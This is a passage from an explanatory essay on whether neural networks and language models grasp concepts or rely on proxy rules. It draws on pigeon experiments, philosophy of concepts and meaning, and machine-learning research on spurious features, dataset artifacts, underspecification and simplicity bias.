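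Later experiments tested whether pigeons relied on the background. Delius and colleagues report that in 1984 the psychologist S. L. Greene found pigeons using mostly unidentified background features to sort pictures with people from pictures without. Edwards and Honig (1987) prevented this by training pigeons on matched pairs of pictures, which showed the same background with and without a person. Those birds learned to sort the pictures by whether a person was present. Other experimenters later pasted people onto backgrounds from the pictures without people, much as birds are pasted onto backgrounds in Waterbirds. Two pigeons that had earned food for pecking at people treated these composites as pictures of people. Two that had earned food for pecking at pictures *without* people responded at an intermediate rate, so the choice of which pictures to reward may affect which rule a learner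 acquires.

The pigeons also may not have recognized people in the pictures at all. Herrnstein and Loveland had suggested that the birds learned quickly because they already had the concept of a person and only needed to apply it to photographs. Dittrich, Adam and colleagues (2010) tested this idea in *Pigeons identify individual humans but show no sign of recognizing them in photographs*. They divided 16 pigeons into two groups, each of which got all its food from one man. The birds became more active when their own feeder walked in than when somebody else did, but this difference disappeared when he wore a mask. The researchers then trained the birds to peck at photographs of both feeders but not at those of two strangers. The birds learned the photographs of their own feeder no faster than those of the other group's feeder, whom they had never met. Photographs reproduce colour for human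 eyes, and pigeons see colour differently, so a pigeon may have a concept of a person but not apply it to photographs, in which case it learns something else from them.

Psychologists also disagree about the word "concept". Pusch and colleagues use *perceptual category* for a group of things that look alike in some way, and reserve "concept" for groups whose members need not look alike, such as things with the same use. By that definition, Herrnstein and Loveland's pigeons learned a perceptual category. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) think pigeons probably reduce complicated picture problems to a few visual features or dimensions.

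Pigeons can do better than that with enough variety in training. In an experiment that Delius and colleagues describe, pigeons saw one picture and then had to choose the same picture from a pair. Birds trained with 152 different pictures chose correctly 80% of the time with new ones. Birds trained with only two pictures were correct 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rule "choose the same picture" fits both groups' training trials, but only the first group had learned it. Sameness is a relation between pictures and has no appearance of its own, so Pusch and colleagues would count this as a concept too. In *Concept Learning in Animals*, Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues (2008) argue that animals show several kinds of concept that people have claimed are uniquely human.

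### Reasons, recombination and inference

Most philosophers think having a concept requires more than the ability to sort things. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), the British philosopher Christopher Peacocke proposed to define each concept by its *possession condition*, a statement of what a thinker must be able to do to have it. His clearest example is the concept expressed by "and". To have it, you must find it compelling to infer "it is raining and it is cold" from "it is raining" and "it is cold", and to infer each part from the whole. You must also find these inferences compelling because of their form, without having derived them from anything else. The condition for "red" involves perception. Roughly, you must be willing to judge that a thing is red when you see it as red, and because you see it that way.

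By Peacocke's standard, a classifier must apply a label because of the right grounds. A network that labels a gull "waterbird" because of the sea behind it fails on that image even though the label is correct, just as it would fail on a gull in a forest. A tester would therefore write down the grounds on which someone with the concept applies it, and check whether the network's labels depend on them.

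Those grounds are hard to write down for most everyday words. Herrnstein and colleagues looked through hundreds of their own photographs and could not list what the trees had in common. A tree in a picture need not be green, leafy, woody or branching, and many things that are not trees have those features. They compared this to Wittgenstein's idea of *family resemblance*, in which the members of a group share overlapping features but no single feature is common to all of them.

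Gareth Evans proposed a different requirement in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). According to his *generality constraint*, anyone who can think that $a$ is $F$ and that $b$ is $G$ can also think that $a$ is $G$ and that $b$ is $F$. If you can think that the gull is hungry and that the duck is asleep, you can also think that the gull is asleep. A Waterbirds network can only give one of two verdicts about the current image, and it cannot combine either verdict with anything else. It cannot represent that the last bird was a waterbird, or that waterbirds are rare. It therefore fails Evans's test, and would fail even if it sorted birds flawlessly by their bills and feet. The test shows whether a system has thoughts made of parts, but not whether it uses a proxy.

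Language models combine words freely, so they seem to meet this requirement. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp pointed out in 2009 that this ability has weaker and stronger forms. An animal that has seen blue insects and green fruit might be able to register a blue fruit only when it encounters one. A person can consider whether there are any blue fruits, and reason about what would follow, while looking at something else. The useful test for language models is what they can do with an unfamiliar combination they have produced.

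The American philosopher Brandom compares a person who reports "That's red" with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things. The two may be equally reliable, but Brandom notes that reliable responses are common in nature. Iron rusts in damp places and not in dry ones, and in that sense it classifies places as damp or dry. He holds that the person has a concept and the parrot lacks one because the person's report has a role in reasoning. The report implies that the thing is coloured and rules out its being green all over. Brandom built on the work of Sellars, who had argued similarly in 1956 that nobody can have the concept of a colour without having many other concepts too.

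This suggests asking a classifier what follows from its verdicts, but trained responses could pass that test. One could train the parrot to squawk "That's coloured" straight after "That's red", or add an output to the network that produces "animal" whenever it produces "waterbird". A better test is to give the system evidence against its verdict. If it labels an object "waterbird" and is then given evidence that the object is a painted rock, it should withdraw both "waterbird" and "animal", which a chain of trained responses would not do.

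Jerry Fodor objected that this account offers no good way to determine which inferences matter. If all of them do, a biologist and a child have different concepts of a duck, and so do any two people who disagree about ducks. If only some do, the account needs a principled line between inferences that belong to a word's meaning and inferences that rest on ordinary facts, and Quine had given strong reasons to doubt that there is one. Fodor also thought the account circular, because a person must already understand "and" to draw the right conclusions from "it is raining and it is cold".

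On Fodor's own view, having the concept of a dog is just being able to think about dogs *as such*. The words "as such" matter because different concepts can apply to exactly the same things. Every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, so someone who sorts figures by counting their sides will always agree with someone who counts their angles. But thinking of a figure as three-sided is different from thinking of it as three-angled. Since no case could separate these two concepts, Fodor concluded that having a concept cannot consist in sorting. This view is hard to use when testing a classifier unless there is some way to tell what its internal states are about.

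### The frog problem

Frogs catch flies by snapping at small dark things that move. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described nerve fibres in the frog's eye that respond to such things. A frog will also snap at a small pellet if someone moves it in the right way. The fibres' response to the pellet is a mistake if it means "fly", but not if it means "small dark moving thing" or "fly or pellet". The last reading raises what philosophers call the *disjunction problem*, which is that a signal can never be wrong if it means whatever sets it off.

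Fred Dretske's answer, developed in the 1980s, begins with information. Smoke indicates fire because, in normal surroundings, there is no smoke without fire. But a signal *represents* something only if it has the function of indicating it, and it gets that function when evolution or learning gives it control of some behaviour because of what it indicates. A signal can fail to perform its function, so misfires are possible. The frog's fibres came to control its tongue because they indicated flies, so they fail to perform their function when they fire at a pellet.

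Dretske illustrated a difficulty with this using marine bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards, so the bacteria swim down, away from surface water whose oxygen would poison them. If someone moves them to the southern hemisphere, they swim up and die. The history of the species fits the claim that the magnets' function is to indicate safe water, which they fail to do in the south. It also fits the claim that their function is to indicate magnetic north, which they do perfectly everywhere, and that the bacteria depend on this as a proxy for safe water.

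Fodor tried to explain meaning without appealing to functions. Suppose you sometimes call a horse "cow" on a dark night. You would not do that if you did not also call cows "cow", but you would still call cows "cow" if you never made that mistake. Fodor called this one-way dependence of the mistake on the correct use *asymmetric dependence*, and proposed that a word or signal means the thing on which its other uses depend. Flies set off the frog's fibres only because they are small, dark and moving, so on this account the fibres mean "small dark moving thing". Many people dislike this answer, but Fodor accepted it, along with the conclusion that a frog snapping at a pellet has not misperceived anything.

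Ruth Millikan looked instead at what uses the signal. The frog's tongue and stomach respond to the signal from the fibres, and their responses have helped frogs survive only when there was food in front of the frog. On her view, the signal therefore means something like "frog food here", and is false when a pellet triggers it. This holds even if most signals are false, because a thing can have a function it seldom performs, as sperm have the function of fertilising an egg though most never do. Fodor replied that natural selection cannot favour one property over another if the two always occur together, and that where all small dark moving things are flies, a frog that catches one kind of thing also catches the other.

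Fodor's point applies to the version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the bird. Training on that version cannot have favoured an internal signal for waterbirds over one for water.

A network that classifies birds entirely by the background will call a gull in a bamboo forest a landbird. By Fodor's test, its label "waterbird" is about water, because gulls trigger the label only because they usually have water behind them, and water would trigger it even without a gull. The network has then made no mistake about the forest, which contains no water. By Millikan's test, the label is about waterbirds, because the people who use it to count birds need it to match the birds, so the network has misclassified the gull. Dretske's account could support either conclusion, depending on whether the signal's job is described as indicating water or indicating birds.

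Developers can use both of the first two answers. Fodor's test has them consider what the verdict would be without the water, which they need to know to predict what the network will do next. Millikan's answer gives them a reason to call that behaviour an error.

### Meaning what other people mean

The accounts of Peacocke, Evans and Brandom require a lot of the individual thinker. *Externalists* about concepts think that possessing a concept depends largely on things outside the thinker's head. Hilary Putnam admitted in 1975 that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He still meant elms when he said "elm", because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell them apart.

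Tyler Burge made a similar case in 1979. A man who has had arthritis for years, and knows a fair amount about it, tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts this and asks what is wrong with his thigh. Burge argued that the man had the concept of arthritis all along and had a false belief about it. If he had meant some other condition by "arthritis", one that can occur in thighs, he would have had nothing to take back. His willingness to accept correction from people who know better, which philosophers call *deference*, helps give his word the same meaning as theirs.

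In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply externalism to a neural network. They imagine a bank that uses a program called SmartCredit to score loan applicants. Nobody can say how the program reaches its scores, and its internal workings may not correspond to anything a banker would recognise. Cappelen and Dever argue that its outputs can still be about creditworthiness because of how the program came about and how it fits into human practices. They think theories of meaning focus too much on features peculiar to human minds, and that philosophers should adapt these theories to other systems.

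Some philosophers have argued that chatbots could also share human concepts in this way. A medical chatbot has never had a headache, but it can learn about its users' headaches from what they type, and it can adopt their corrections when it misuses a word. It would have good textbook knowledge and no experience, the reverse of Burge's patient, but externalists generally allow that someone can have a concept with very incomplete knowledge of the thing.

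Deference is harder to find in an image classifier. Its weights stay fixed in use, so it will call the same gull a landbird however often an ornithologist objects. Its developers can retrain it on the ornithologist's labels, so perhaps the network and its developers together defer to experts. But that standard seems too weak. Someone could label each photograph "waterbird" or "landbird" by tossing a coin, and promise to replace the coin if ornithologists complained. Hardly anyone would say that the coin had a concept, so externalists need a further condition, such as that the outputs track waterbirds at least roughly. The background rule meets that condition on the Waterbirds training images.

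Under externalism, therefore, a system that uses a proxy rule can easily have the intended concept and apply it badly. This fits how developers talk about errors, but it means a system can have the concept without being at all reliable in new conditions.

### Models that can define a concept and misapply it

Unlike the pigeons, which sorted photographs without being able to say anything about them, language models can explain a concept but fail to apply it. In one example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that did not rhyme. It correctly answered that the word did not rhyme when asked about it.

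Mancoridis and colleagues explain why this matters through an account of how exams work. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that marks each possible example or definition as valid or invalid, with $f^{*}$ as the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways, which make up a set $\mathcal{F}_h$. Somebody who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A short list of questions $S$ can therefore be enough to expose every human misunderstanding:

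$$\text{if } f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^{*}(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^{*}$$

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines a *keystone set* as the smallest set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they understand the concept. A model might misunderstand the concept in ways that no person does, so it could answer every question correctly without having the concept. The paper calls this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend. The argument works because people hardly ever form most of the rival rules that would fit the same answers, which is also why they can learn from each other's examples despite Kripke's sceptic.

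"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias. It used a correct definition as the keystone, the answer that would indicate understanding in a person. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by saying whether something was an example (classification), producing an example that met certain constraints (generation), and altering something so that it became an example or stopped being one (editing). The reported failure rates were 55% for classification and 40% each for generation and editing.

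The 55% figure is double the actual error rate on the classification questions, which was about 27.5%. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled it so that guessing on yes-or-no questions, which would get half of them wrong, would appear as 100%. Critics objected that this makes the results look worse than they are. Mancoridis and colleagues did not double the other two figures, so it would be a mistake to halve all three. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at generation, with 23% wrong, and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL did worst, with 62%.

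The models made many errors, but these do not necessarily show that they lacked the concepts. The experiment had no human control group. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make, but plenty of students can recite a definition and then fail to apply it. Giving a correct definition may therefore be a poor test of understanding even for people. But when they also required a model to answer some classification questions correctly before crediting it with the concept, its performance on further questions improved only modestly. Some of the labels are also debatable. For psychological biases, the examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists hired online decided which biases the posts showed.

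A second experiment helps to distinguish a model that consistently applies its own mistaken version of a concept from one that has no stable version. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation which it was. With the doubling removed, GPT-4o's two answers conflicted 32% of the time and those of OpenAI's o3-mini 1.5% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's answers conflicted only 2% of the time, although it got about a quarter of the classification questions wrong in the first experiment. Its results look more like a settled misunderstanding, or disagreement with the people who wrote the labels, than like confusion. But the models generate their own examples in this test, and those examples may be easy to classify.

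GPT-4o's result is the stranger one for anyone looking for proxy rules, because a model that contradicts itself a third of the time is not following any single rule, right or wrong, across the two tasks. A network that sorts birds by background is at least consistent. All of these models were released by early 2025, so the figures describe an older generation.

### Models that apply rules much as people do

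Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, first released in 2025 and since extended to newer models. They asked how models decide whether someone has broken a rule. People consider both a rule's wording and its purpose, which can conflict. Suppose a flat bans shoes to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand new shoes violates only the wording, while a visitor with filthy bare feet violates only the purpose.

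In the first experiment, 115 people and four models, including GPT-4o, judged cases under four rules like this one. Some of the cases were already on the web, and Nunes and colleagues wrote the others after the models' training data ended. Wording and purpose both affected every model's judgments, in the new cases as well as the old. Nunes and colleagues had tried to match the new cases to the old ones exactly, but people and all four models gave slightly less weight to the wording in the new ones. A model that had memorised published answers could not have picked up a difference that the experimenters themselves had missed.

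A second experiment used four newer, cheaper models and varied the instructions and the order of the answer scale. Each model's average ratings correlated strongly with people's, with correlations between 0.775 and nearly 1 and a median of about 0.91. In the last experiment, five models released by July 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judged cases using low, medium and high amounts of reasoning. Wording and purpose affected the models' judgements at every level, though wording affected Claude Sonnet 5's somewhat less as it reasoned more. That experiment reused published cases, so it adds little to the argument against memorisation.

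Nunes and colleagues also told models to hurry. People who have only four seconds to answer rely more on a rule's purpose than people who have to wait fifteen seconds. The models produced a single number in both conditions, so they had the same amount of computation in each, and Nunes and colleagues reasoned that a competent model should ignore the instruction. GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.2 did ignore it. The other six models tested this way did not, and only two of those six clearly showed the full human pattern. It is not obvious what a model should do here, because some of the instructions told it to act as a participant in a psychology study, and a model that was good at playing a hurried participant would have changed its answers.

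These experiments include cases in which a rule's wording and purpose disagree, so they can rule out the proxies of going only by the wording or only by the purpose, but they leave other proxies open. In the restaurant cases, the rule forbids dogs so that pets will not disturb the customers, and the animals that defeat its purpose are "unruly", "naughty" or "noisy". A model that added points for a dog and more points for an unflattering adjective would show effects of both wording and purpose. Cases with a quiet guide dog and an unruly waiter would help to test for this.

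The two papers are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Mancoridis and colleagues count every wrong answer, while Nunes and colleagues mostly compare averages over many runs, which hide the kind of inconsistency GPT-4o showed. Rule-breaking also comes up constantly in ordinary text, unlike Pareto optimality. Because people disagree about guide dogs, Nunes and colleagues can test only whether a model judges as people do. That test suits an externalist or a follower of Kripke's communal view better than it would suit Fodor.

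### What a proxy rule fails

The standards disagree most sharply over a network that sorts birds by background alone:

| Standard | Test | How the background network does |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Does it sort new cases correctly? | Fails only where bird and background disagree |
| Possession conditions (Peacocke) | Does it judge on the right grounds? | Fails everywhere, even when its verdict is right |
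| Generality constraint (Evans) | Can it recombine the concept with others? | Fails, as would a network that sorted by the bird |
| Inferential role (Sellars, Brandom) | Does it draw consequences, and withdraw them when the verdict falls? | Fails, as would a network that sorted by the bird |
| Function of indicating (Dretske) | What did the signal indicate that explains why training strengthened it? | Unclear if bird and background always matched in training |
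| Asymmetric dependence (Fodor) | Does the verdict survive when the water goes? | Fails, since its verdict is about water |
| Use of the signal (Millikan) | What must be true for the verdict to serve its users? | Passes, with many false verdicts |
| Deference (Burge) | Does its use change when experts correct it? | Fails alone, but may pass if retraining by its developers counts |

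## Listing the rules that the training examples leave open

Whichever standard developers choose, they can test a network only against rival rules they have thought of, and there are many possible rivals. Suppose each input consists of ten yes-or-no answers, which makes 1,024 possible inputs, and developers have labelled 1,000 of them. A rule can give either verdict on each of the other 24, so $2^{24}$ rules, or 16,777,216, fit every label. Most of these are contrived, like quus and grue, and nobody expects training to produce them. The rivals worth listing agree with the intended concept on nearly all the training examples and are easy enough for a training procedure to find.

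### What a proxy rule can cost

Take the verdicts $c(x)$ of the intended concept and $p(x)$ of a proxy rule. Wherever they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only disagreeing cases can make one more accurate than the other. On any population $D$,

$$\text{accuracy}_D(c) - \text{accuracy}_D(p) \le P_D\big(c(x) \neq p(x)\big)$$

If all the labels are right, the two sides are equal. Wrong labels can shrink the gap. In Waterbirds, for example, a towhee (a landbird) that is pasted onto a lake and mislabelled as a waterbird fits the background rule but not the intended concept.

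A classifier that goes by the background mislabels about 5% of examples from the Waterbirds training distribution, judged by the data set's own labels. After a distribution shift, its error rate can be anything up to 100%, because it depends on which cases turn up later, and the training examples don't limit that.

The cases where the two rules disagree are also the only training examples whose labels fit one rule but not the other. Waterbirds has 240 of them among 4,795 images. The harsher version, in which every bird matches its background, has none, so more images of the same kind would not help distinguish the rules. A classifier trained to detect true statements has the same problem if every true statement in its training set is also one that people believe.

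A sample without disagreeing cases shows that they are rare in the population it came from. If they make up a share $\varepsilon$ of that population, a random sample of $n$ examples misses them all with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For 4,795 images, this probability is below 5% whenever $\varepsilon$ is more than about 1 in 1,600. Developers who found no disagreeing cases could be fairly confident that the true share was lower than that, but they would not learn how common such cases are in other populations.

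### Searching for candidate proxies

Developers can look for proxies by training a classifier on a part of the input that should not be enough to determine the answer. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) did this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. In the task they studied, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to say whether the hypothesis must be true if the premise is (entailment), cannot be true (contradiction), or might be (neutral). They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right on SNLI, a large data set for this task, where always giving the most common answer would have scored 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common answer.

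The clues came from habits that crowd workers developed to save time when writing the examples. Each worker saw a premise and had to write one hypothesis of each kind. One worker wrote a contradiction to a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks by adding "not". Words such as "nobody" and "never" were strong signs of contradiction throughout the data. So was "cat", probably because many premises described photographs of dogs. To write an entailment, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" or "outdoors". The instructions may have taught them to do this, since the sample entailment was about animals outdoors. Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer, because workers added a reason or a purpose.

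A score of 67% shows that the hypothesis alone was enough to classify many examples, but not that a network given both sentences ignores the premise. Gururangan and colleagues split the test examples by whether their simple classifier had got them right, then tested three stronger networks on each group. The best network scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the simple classifier had got right and 72.7% on those it had got wrong. A network that used only the simple classifier's cues would have scored close to 0% on the second group, so this one had learned a good deal more. The 21-point gap still suggests that it relied partly on those cues, although examples without obvious giveaways may also be harder for other reasons.

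The problem extended beyond these two data sets. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), another group found that models given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common answer on six of ten data sets for the task.

A data set can contain proxies even if a classifier given only part of the input scores poorly. Some proxies depend on both parts. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, and a classifier that never sees the premise cannot detect this overlap. A low score may also just mean that the examples are hard. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that models given only the hypothesis did poorly on its new examples. But on the second of its three rounds, a model trained on the new data scored 43.3% with both sentences and 42.6% with the hypothesis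 alone, so the premise hardly helped.

Another method is to train a model on a label that the input should not reveal. Researchers led by Dartmouth Health found that a model could appear to predict from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer. Such a result suggests that the images carry other information about the patients or where they were treated, which a model trained to find a real disease could also use.

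### Auditing the records that come with the data

Many data sets come with records of where, when and how somebody collected each example. Developers can check whether these records predict the label. A tool called G-AUDIT, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, automates the check, and ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported on it in July 2026. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe how it works. They give each recorded attribute two scores. Its *utility* is the amount that knowing the attribute $A$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$:

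$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for something already known. In Waterbirds, the entropy of the label is 0.78 bits because most of the birds are landbirds. Knowing the background reduces it to 0.24 bits, so the utility of the background is 0.54 bits, before the corrections for chance that Drenkow and colleagues apply.

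The network usually does not receive the records, so an attribute with high utility is dangerous only if the network can infer it from the input. The second score, *detectability*, therefore measures how well a separate model can predict the attribute from the input. That model could instead recognise the disease and guess the attribute from it. Where the disease affects the input, the audit prevents this by training one model per label.

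Drenkow and colleagues tried the audit on a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, leaving out those with incomplete records. The task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
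| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Few people would have thought of image height as a sign of cancer. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that it is a proxy for the camera or the clinic. They had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, so the original height must have left other traces in the resized images.

One experiment tested how much damage a utility as small as 0.05 could do. It used images with an artificial mark that agreed with the label just often enough to have a chosen utility. A classifier trained on these images was then tested on images where the mark always indicated the wrong label. At the utilities in the top rows of the table, the classifier's AUC fell by about 0.2. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random malignant image above a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The drop is roughly a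 worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and was misleading in every test image.

The audit also found proxies in other kinds of data. When the task was to spot stigmatising language in hospital notes, the clinical specialty had more utility than the patient's race or sex for two of the three kinds of language. Specialty can be a proxy for both, since the gynaecology patients were all women and about 95% of the children's patients were Black. In intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values. For example, the records stored a missing temperature as a negative number, and whether anyone took a patient's temperature may indicate how ill the patient seemed.

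An audit of this kind can rank only recorded attributes. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives an example from Mathias Unberath, one of the tool's developers. If a cancer clinic often photographs tumours next to a ruler and a general clinic does not, a network can learn that rulers mean cancer. The skin records did not list rulers, so the audit could at best have flagged a recorded attribute that correlates with them, such as image height. The scores also cannot separate a proxy from a legitimate clue. Age ranks fourth in utility, and older people do get more skin cancer. Drenkow and colleagues accept that someone who knows the subject has to decide which high-scoring attributes are a problem.

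### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

Even a complete list of rival rules would not show which one a particular training run will produce. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the other random choices in training. The researchers also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, all starting from weights that earlier training on a far bigger image collection had produced. Then they tested the networks on ordinary held-out photographs, on distorted versions, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. Average accuracy is in percent, with the standard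 deviation across copies in brackets:

| Test images | ResNet50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet50 scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on distorted ones, so picking the copy that did best on ordinary photographs would not have helped. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

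Medical systems showed signs of the same thing. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied in accuracy on different skin types. The samples were small, so most of the variation between skin types could have been chance, though for one type it seemed to be more than that.

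Underspecification differs from another failure, in which using the proxy makes a classifier more accurate on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged suspicious. A doctor may have known things about the patient that the photograph did not show, so the ink carried extra information. The most accurate classifier for that data would use the ink, so every copy should fail in the same way on a lesion that no doctor has marked. Copies of an underspecified system fail in different ways, so training a few more copies and comparing them is an easy way to notice underspecification. However, the comparison does not identify the rule that any copy uses. A network that does badly on pixelated photographs might rely on fine texture or on something else that pixelation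 destroys.

### Which rule training tends to find

Every learning method has an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it learn one rule rather than another that fits the data equally well. Researchers used to welcome a bias towards simple rules because they thought it explained why networks with millions of weights do well on new data instead of merely memorising the old. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that this bias can also do harm.

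They needed data in which they could define simplicity, so they built their own. Each input was a list of 50 numbers, several of which could reveal the label. One number was simple because a single cut at zero separated the positive examples above it from the negative examples below. The others were complex because positive and negative examples alternated along each one in, say, five bands, so a rule needed four cuts. A large network could easily have used all of these numbers together.

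The trained networks used only the simple feature, even when there were 249 complex ones. Shuffling the simple feature's values between examples reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex features' values changed nothing. Four standard image networks did the same with pictures that showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. They classified the pictures entirely by the digit, though one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the digits could not be used.

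In those tests both kinds of feature predicted the label very well, so ignoring one did no harm on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues then added noise to the simple feature so that it was right only 95% of the time, about as often as the background is in Waterbirds, while the complex features were still always right. The networks kept using the simple feature, and their test accuracy was about 95%. When the researchers removed that feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%. A held-out test would have shown the 5% error rate in the first case, but not that a perfect rule was available.

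It is uncertain how far this carries over to photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such experiments use partly artificial data because nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a "feature". For example, nobody knows how to count the cuts that "waterbird" needs, as one can for a band pattern.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that are often lumped together as simplicity. A feature's *predictivity* is how often it gives the right label, and its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They made data with two features, an intended one and a proxy. The intended feature predicted the label 90% of the time, and the proxy predicted it at most that often. They made the proxy more available by scaling up the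 numbers that encoded it. Since neither feature was perfect, even an ideal classifier would have used both to some extent, so they measured how much more a network relied on the proxy than the ideal classifier did.

When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied too much on the more available one. When the proxy's numbers were 64 times as large, networks relied too much on the proxy even when it was only 85% predictive. Deeper networks were more biased toward the more available feature. Networks whose layers only add and multiply by fixed weights had little of this bias, but adding one layer of the nonlinear units that nearly all modern networks use was enough to produce it.

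In images, a feature's availability can depend on its size. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each picture and used the colour of each shape as a feature. ResNet18 relied too much on the colour of the bigger shape, even when it was the less predictive of the two. This may partly explain why networks trained on Waterbirds use the background, which usually fills more of the picture than the bird.

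### A theorem about a proxy and an XOR rule

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that something like this must happen in one simple case. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all either 1 or −1. The label is

$$y = -x_1x_2$$

so it is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. Logicians call this rule exclusive or, or XOR. The third number is a proxy that equals the label except in a share $\lambda$ of cases, and all the remaining numbers are noise.

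The proxy has a head start because $x_3$ is the only one of the three numbers that correlates with the label on its own. The average of $y \times x_3$ is $1 - 2\lambda$, which is close to 1 if disagreeing cases are rare. The averages of $y \times x_1$ and $y \times x_2$ are both zero, because knowing only one of these two numbers doesn't help predict whether they differ. At the start of training, slightly more weight on the proxy lowers the loss immediately, while the network can benefit from $x_1$ and $x_2$ only by combining them.

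The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer, trained by *stochastic gradient descent*, the usual method, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. Every batch is new. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the weights on the proxy grow exponentially at first and soon determine nearly every classification. The weights for XOR grow too, but from a much smaller start. The network then classifies the agreeing cases so confidently that their loss is close to zero. Those cases now hardly change the weights, so the XOR weights nearly stop growing. By the time the network would have learned XOR without the proxy, its accuracy is close to 100% on agreeing cases and close to 0% on disagreeing ones, approaching these limits as $d$ grows.

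The proof needs several assumptions about the size of the network, its starting weights, the learning rate and the batches. The most restrictive one is that $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer, faster than $1/\log d$. Real data sets often have a fixed share of disagreeing cases, such as the 5% in Waterbirds. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and an analysis of a single simplified unit. In the simulations, the network could eventually learn XOR if the share was large enough. It did not discard the proxy, and different parts of the network came to handle the two features. In the simplified analysis, the XOR weights grow at the rate

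$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

once the proxy has settled. This is 0.28 if 5% of cases disagree, 0.09 if 1% do and 0.014 if one in a thousand does. Cutting the share from 5% to 0.1% would therefore make XOR take roughly twenty times as long to catch up. If the same holds for larger networks, whether one ends up with the intended rule depends partly on when its developers stop training. The ResNet50 that Sagawa and colleagues stopped after one pass through Waterbirds, which had the worst accuracy on its worst group, fits this picture.

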